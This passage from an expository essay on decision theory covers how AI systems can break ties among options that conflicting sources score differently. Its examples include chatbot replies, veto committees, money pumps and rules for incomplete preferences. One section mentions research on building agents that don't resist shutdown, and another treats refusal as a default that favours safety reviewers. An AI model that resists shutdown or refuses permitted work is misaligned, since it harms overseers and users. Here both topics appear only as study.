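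Random priority also needs many draws to represent many sources. If 100 sources each have a different favourite, each favourite has a 1% chance of being chosen in any one draw and a 37% chance of never being chosen in 100 draws. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024) re-analyses an experiment with 100 conflicting objectives. Lexicase selection kept the best solutions for about 40 of them, while a method that selects directly by dominance kept about 90. This matters for Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, which relies on lexicase selection to preserve each group's reward function.

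### Ways of not deciding

Eckersley lists six possible responses for a system whose sources disagree and leave it with incomparable options: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research that might break the tie. He admits that none is ideal.

Doing nothing is also an option with consequences. If a chatbot refuses to answer a medical question, patients, doctors and safety reviewers could score the refusal like any other reply. If safety reviewers like refusals more than patients do, refusing whenever the groups disagree favours the safety reviewers.

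Searching harder may also make the problem worse. If n replies have independent random scores from d sources, without ties, the chance that one reply is best on every source is

$$n \times \frac{1}{n^d} = n^{1-d}.$$

If three sources rank replies independently, the chance that they share a favourite is 4% with five replies and 0.01% with 100. A longer search finds better candidates but also gives each source a more extreme favourite. Searching is more useful when the criteria are yes-or-no, because one reply may meet them all. Research can help if the sources disagree about facts, but not if they have different preferences.

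Choosing at random from the undominated options gives each one the same chance, but doesn't necessarily treat the sources equally. An even lottery over Replies 1, 2, 4 and 5 gives average scores of 4.5 from patients, 4.5 from doctors and 6.5 on safety, and it sends Reply 5 a quarter of the time. Eckersley sees an advantage in choosing randomly among well-supported actions, because this doesn't systematically favour the same objectives. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for choices like a holiday destination but often inappropriate for grave decisions. Randomisation breaks the link between an agent's reasons and its action, which partly releases the agent from accountability. For AI agents this matters only if they can be accountable, and Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that they can.

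### Asking people and offering several answers

A system that asks for help whenever more than one option survives the filter would ask far too often. With five replies and three independent sources, it would ask 96% of the time. Eckersley suggests that the system estimate each option's probability of being best and ask only when the leader is ahead of the runner-up by less than some margin δ.

In the earlier range of weights for the replies, safety has a weight of 0.2 and patients have a weight between 0.3 and 0.5. If every point in that range is equally likely, Reply 4 has a 50% chance of being best, Reply 2 has 43% and Reply 1 has 7%. Reply 4 leads by seven percentage points, so the chatbot sends it if the margin is five points and asks if the margin is ten. The developer has to choose both the margin and the probabilities, which are a form of weighting.

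Asking also passes the choice to whoever answers. A patient would probably choose Reply 1 and a doctor Reply 4, so choosing the reviewer effectively sets the priority order. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will apply priorities they haven't stated. Referral makes more sense when the question is important, there is time to discuss it, and the reviewer has the authority to decide.

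The chatbot could instead show the user all four undominated replies. This suits a choice that affects only the user, but it again gives patients priority over doctors. A patient also might not understand why doctors rated Reply 1 so low, and reading several answers takes time. With ten independent sources and 100 candidate replies, about 94 would be undominated, so the system would need another rule for choosing which to show.

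Offering several answers is more practical when one decision covers many cases. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of liver allocation policies and compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distance. The researchers identified the undominated policies and left the choice to the policy community. Once officials choose a policy, it ranks the candidates for each liver automatically, so nobody has to debate who should receive a liver when one becomes available.

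### Applying weights after training

If users know their own priorities, a developer can leave the weights out of training and let each user apply their own weights to the results. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this is better under certain conditions, because weights used in training can change what a model learns.

Suppose showing a bad reply carries a penalty of 3 and withholding a good one carries a penalty of 1. The system should then show a reply only if the probability that it is acceptable is at least 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose also that a model trained without these penalties accurately estimates this probability as 90% for half of the replies and 10% for the other half. Showing only the first half gives an average penalty of 0.2.

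A developer could penalise one kind of error more heavily during training. In principle, this could give the same result, but training also limits complexity, for example through weight decay, and a model trained with the weighted penalty may learn fewer fine distinctions. Changing the threshold afterwards can't recover them. Suppose the weighted model separates the replies less well, so its accurate estimates are 70% and 30%. Neither reaches the 75% threshold, so the system withholds every reply, at an average loss of 0.5.

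Gans proves that training without preferences is at least as good as training with them for every decision that depends on the estimated probability of a single yes-or-no outcome. The proof assumes that adding preferences makes further learning less valuable and that the resulting models can be ranked by how informative they are. These conditions don't always hold. For the usual weighted penalty, the first is guaranteed only if neither error weight exceeds 1, with the overall scale of the penalty fixed. Otherwise, adding preferences could make the model more informative.

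According to a separate theorem on RLHF with several criteria, if a developer trains strongly on one set of weights and some users have others, choosing the best response after learning a user's weights gives a higher expected reward. With equal weights on the three panels, strong training makes the chatbot send Reply 4 almost every time. For a user who gives patients' scores a weight of 0.8 and the other two panels 0.1 each, Reply 4 is worth 3.2 and Reply 1 is worth 7.8. If half of users have these weights and half have equal weights, the average reward is 4.6 with training on equal weights and 6.9 with replies chosen after learning each user's weights.

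This comparison is too favourable to late weighting because it assumes that finding the best response takes no computation. In practice, the system has to generate and score many candidates for each question. If the original model writes a suitable reply only 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including one. Gans shows that training on a correct reward helps when everyone has the same stable priorities. Such training also avoids repeating the search for each question.

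Users may also be unable or unwilling to apply their own weights. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. The study recommended giving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. In Gans's model, building preferences into training is better when the attention it saves users is worth more than the information it loses. This holds only if the developer can't offer a simpler interface, such as risk categories or explicit recommendations, which might save users the same attention without any loss in training. But whoever chooses the categories or writes the recommendations builds the tie-breaking rule into them.

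Late weighting also has the same limits as the user-set weights in MAESTRO. Giving everyone the same answer still requires a single set of weights, and a weighted sum can't reach every compromise.

### When the filter matters

Many tie-breaking rules, including the sum with positive weights, the product of positive scores, leximin and random priority, never pick a dominated option. A developer who uses one of these rules and has every source's scores could therefore skip the dominance filter and get the same answer.

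The filter does matter for rules that can pick a dominated option, such as maximin, an even lottery over all the replies, or lexicase selection with slack. It can also change the result of rules that depend on which options are listed. In the colour example, removing the dominated green option changes the Borda winner from red to blue. The filter also saves time when people make the final choice, since with three independent sources they would have to consider only about 14 of 100 replies.

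The filter narrows the choice most when there are few sources, many options and a fair amount of agreement. With many sources or opposed interests, the tie-breaking rule almost entirely determines the outcome. Even with the chatbot's three sources, the filter removes only one reply, which every panel scores within one point of Reply 2. The tie-breaking rule then determines whether patients get a reply they score 9 or one they score 1.

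## Sequences of choices, defaults and exploitation

The tie-breaking rules so far apply to a single choice from a complete list. An agent may instead start with a default option and encounter the others one at a time. It can then end up with a dominated option even if no single step violates the dominance ranking.

### Two ways to end up with a dominated option

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of two people, John and David, who have to share a pizza. The table shows how much each values the toppings.

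| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Sausage dominates every other topping, and every other topping dominates cheese. Of the three in between, pepperoni dominates mushroom, and anchovy is not ranked against either.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and will swap it only if neither objects. Someone offers them anchovy, and John refuses. If they had accepted, the next offer would have been to swap the anchovy for pepperoni, but David would have refused that. They keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni and would have accepted a direct swap. The result therefore depends on which swaps people offer.

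A more permissive chooser accepts any swap unless the new option ranks below the current one. Starting with pepperoni, it may swap to anchovy and then to mushroom, because neither new topping ranks below the one it replaces. But both John and David like mushroom less than pepperoni. A trader could sell them back the pepperoni for a small fee, which both would gladly pay, and then repeat the swaps.

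Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes two standards that these failures might violate. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if, in addition, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences do not settle the choice. Both choosers are unexploitable but not opportunistic. The veto committee passes up a gain, and the permissive chooser may accept a loss, though its preferences do not compel it to.

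### Why a veto committee can't be exploited

Four years before *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth had defended veto committees in a post called *Why Subagents?*. The argument has three steps:

1. The committee accepts a swap only if it makes no member worse off.
2. No member's utility can therefore fall over a series of swaps, however long.
3. To exploit the committee, a trader would have to leave it with less than it started with, which would lower some member's utility.

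Wentworth's main example was a financial market, where traders accept only deals that suit them. Such a market can be impossible to exploit even though it does not maximise any single utility function, because the deals it will accept depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth. Wentworth concluded that a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function, was a natural alternative to the usual model of an agent with a single utility function.

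This argument shows only that the committee keeps what it has. The committee can still miss gains that were available to it, as it does with the mushroom pizza.

### Contracting away the vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell now argue that the committee's members would give up some of their vetoes by contract, and that this pushes the committee towards a single utility function. Their argument runs as follows:

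1. Suppose one option is better than another, and a third is unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are an example, and so are Replies 2, 3 and 4 in the chatbot example.
2. The members can agree to allow some swaps into and out of the third option. By choosing how often to allow each kind, they can keep the third option as frequent as before.
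3. The only overall change is that the better option replaces the worse one some of the time, so every member gains on average.
4. The members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until no strong incompleteness remains.
5. A utility function can represent any preferences that aren't strongly incomplete, because unranked options then fall into groups that can share a number.

Suppose that half of the time John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, they end up with mushroom half of the time and anchovy the other half, which is worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. If neither uses his veto, they end up with anchovy half of the time and pepperoni the other half, which is worth 2 on average to John and 2.5 to David.

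The same contract would be bad for David if the mushroom case came up only 20% of the time, because his average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a randomised contract, in which John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with 25% probability. They still get anchovy 80% of the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. John's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

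These contracts bring back fixed weights, because their random draw is in effect a draw between weights. If John and David both give up their vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. A weighted sum gives the same ranking if John's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3 and David has the rest. If the draw lets David keep his veto, pepperoni and anchovy both rank above mushroom but neither replaces the other. That matches a weight of exactly 1/3 for John, at which pepperoni and anchovy tie.

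### How strong is the pressure to sign?

The randomised contract never turns a mushroom pizza into pepperoni. Whenever it makes a difference, it replaces mushroom with anchovy, a swap John dislikes, or anchovy with pepperoni, a swap David dislikes. The gain appears only when we compare the overall chances of each pizza. That comparison relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a gamble. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

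Lederman describes a competing principle that would block the contract, the "vagueness sure thing" axiom studied by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti. Under this axiom, two gambles are unranked if we can pair off their outcomes so that each pair is unranked. Here anchovy pairs with mushroom and pepperoni with anchovy, so the contract would be no improvement. Lederman rejects the axiom, rightly it seems, because it conflicts with stochastic dominance. In any case, John and David would sign the contract whatever the axiom implied for the committee, because each maximises his own expected utility.

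Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers. If John thinks the anchovy case comes up 60% of the time and David thinks 95%, no contract of this kind suits both, because John would want David to give up his veto at least a third as often as John does, and David would agree to at most about a tenth as often. John and David might bet on the offers instead, which would lead to weights that shift with evidence.

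The contract also needs enforcement, because foresight alone isn't enough when each committee member is self-interested. Once they have the anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it than honour his promise. John can foresee this, so without a binding agreement he has good reason to refuse the first swap.

Wentworth and Lorell also point out the oddity that the members think only one swap ahead when trading but plan far ahead when signing. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. That case is the most relevant to reward learning, where annotators sign nothing. A training process that scored policies on the outcomes of long sequences of choices could favour those that had traded away some vetoes, whether or not the developer intended it.

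Real markets are a reason to doubt that this pressure always produces a single utility function. Traders can write contracts, yet as Wentworth and Lorell note, most economists deny that such a function describes most markets. Wentworth and Lorell reply that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to charge for doing so. But the gains may often be too small, or the contracts too hard to design, to make that worthwhile.

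### Remembering rejected options

An agent might also avoid dominated outcomes without completing its preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) examines whether agents that violate the axioms of expected utility would pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they knew in advance what choices they would face. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails.

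Thornley answers that argument with a memory-based rule under which the chooser never picks an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. The permissive chooser turned down pepperoni when it swapped pepperoni for anchovy. Mushroom ranks below pepperoni, so the chooser refuses mushroom and keeps the anchovy, which prevents the trader from selling the pepperoni back.

If an agent's preferences are transitive, and it knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices, following this rule never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C isn't worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against a preference only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left only C, which was worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent wouldn't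 have moved on.

One can still object that a careful agent shouldn't make the first swap, since it gains nothing the agent prefers and makes a later loss possible. This is a reasonable objection for an agent that might forget, but an agent that reliably follows the rule will avoid the loss.

Because dominance is transitive, the agent only has to remember the rejected options that no other rejected option dominates. This list is short when there are few sources, but with many independent sources it can include almost every rejected option.

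Memory doesn't help the chooser that starts with mushroom. The rule allows it to refuse anchovy and keep mushroom, because mushroom doesn't rank below anchovy. The chooser has never turned down pepperoni directly, only a swap that would have led to it, and it has to look ahead to see that. Thornley argues that an agent that fails because it lacks this knowledge has a problem with its information, not its preferences.

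### Choosing whole plans

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares complete plans. In outline, the agent may follow a plan if no plan still available ranks above it now or did at an earlier stage.

If the agent starts with mushroom, it has three plans: keep the mushroom, swap to anchovy and stop, or swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. The last plan ends with pepperoni, which dominates mushroom, so the agent can't keep the mushroom. It accepts the first swap and may end with anchovy or pepperoni. If it starts with pepperoni, it may keep that or swap to anchovy, but it rules out from the start the plan that ends with mushroom. The condition about earlier stages matters once the agent has anchovy, because mushroom would look acceptable if the agent judged the remaining swap by itself.

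Petersen proves that the rule works for agents that plan in different ways:

- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step. It avoids dominated plans if the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. It avoids dominated plans even without that condition, but only if it uses the check on earlier stages. Working backwards without the check can fail.
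- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, so it avoids dominated plans by design.

Planning in this way can take a lot of computation, since 20 yes-or-no offers in a row allow about a million sequences of answers. The usual shortcut, dynamic programming, solves the last choice first and reuses the answer whatever happened before. This doesn't work here, because the choice between anchovy and mushroom depends on whether the agent has turned down pepperoni. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) discusses the same difficulty for other departures from expected utility and proposes methods that remain practical. Jaffray treats resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's successive selves. That is easier to arrange than cooperation between John and David, because the selves share one set of preferences.

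Uncertainty about future offers weakens the protection. Suppose an agent with mushroom thinks there is a 30% chance that a pepperoni offer will follow the anchovy one. Planning to accept both gives John an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, less than the 2 he gets from mushroom. The plan is worse for John but better for David, so it is unranked against keeping the mushroom, and the agent may keep it. If the chance is 50% or more, the plan dominates and the agent has to accept the anchovy. Since these are averages of utilities, the result again depends on how each person's scores are scaled.

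### Does the agent then act as if it had weights?

Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. It would defeat the purpose if an agent could avoid dominated outcomes only by behaving as though it had a complete ranking, so these authors also want to know whether the agent's preferences stay incomplete.

A single run of choices usually fits some set of fixed weights, so only repeated choices and small improvements to the options can reveal whether an agent uses them. If the agent goes from mushroom to anchovy and stops, a weight below 1/3 for John would explain it. If it goes on to pepperoni the next time, the weight would have to be above 1/3. A weight of exactly 1/3 would explain both as a tie, but making the pepperoni slightly better for both people would break the tie in its favour, and Petersen's agent could still choose anchovy.

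Within one sequence, though, the agent's earlier choices do add to its ranking. After swapping pepperoni for anchovy, the agent refuses mushroom, although anchovy and mushroom are unranked. It acts as if it had ruled out any weight above 2/3 for John but had not settled on a particular weight below that.

Petersen sets a limit on this narrowing for agents that discover new options as they go. If the options fall into groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and no pair ranked across groups, then at least as many options stay open as there are groups. The five replies form four groups, with Replies 2 and 3 together and each of the others alone, so at least four options would stay open. But one extra reply with scores of 9, 6 and 5 would dominate both Reply 1 and Reply 2, which are unranked against each other, and the replies would no longer divide into such groups. Real sets of responses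 probably often fail to divide this way.

A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent in effect picks a complete ranking at the start and then follows it. Petersen distinguishes what the agent is permitted to choose from what it happens to choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it was free to choose either. The objection seems fair for an agent that makes one long plan and never starts afresh, because the people affected live with the plan it picked. But a chatbot that answers many separate questions can choose differently each time.

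### The power of the default

Suppose the patients, doctors and safety reviewers form a veto committee that can consider replacing the default with any of the other four replies.

| Default | Final reply | Patients | Doctors | Safety reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | Reply 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Reply 2 | Reply 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reply 3 | Reply 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reply 4 | Reply 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
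| Reply 5 | Reply 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Of the 20 possible swaps between replies, the committee accepts only one, from Reply 3 to Reply 2, and even that depends on the order of offers. If the committee could reach Reply 2 only through Reply 4, patients would block the first step and doctors and safety reviewers would block the second, so the committee would keep Reply 3. A permissive chooser could make the opposite mistake, going from Reply 2 to Reply 4 and then to Reply 3. Thornley's rule would stop that chooser at Reply 4. Petersen's rule would take a chooser that starts at Reply 3 through Reply 4 to Reply 2, or let it stop at Reply 4.

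The committee never moves away from Reply 5, although patients and doctors both rate it lowest. If patients and doctors had equal weights, a weighted sum would keep Reply 5 only if safety had at least 60% of the total weight. Making Reply 5 the default has the same effect without anyone setting a weight. A contract wouldn't help if Reply 5 were the default for every question, because safety reviewers already get their highest score each time and no other reply could compensate them. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts work only when the swaps each side wants come up.

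Training methods that allow no loss to any source, which Tan and colleagues criticise, can get stuck in the same way. The starting policy is the default, and training can stay there if every change would be a loss to a source the policy already favours.

Whatever the default, a plan-based chooser with access to every swap may end with Reply 1, 2, 4 or 5, depending on the tie-breaking rule. But the default also protects people. With Reply 1 as the default, the veto committee guarantees patients a reply they score 9, while a plan-based chooser could move to one they score 1. A developer who keeps the vetoes should therefore choose the default as carefully as a set of weights. With Reply 2 as the default, no group would get a reply it scores below 5. If the default were a refusal that only safety reviewers like, the other two groups would have no way to change it.
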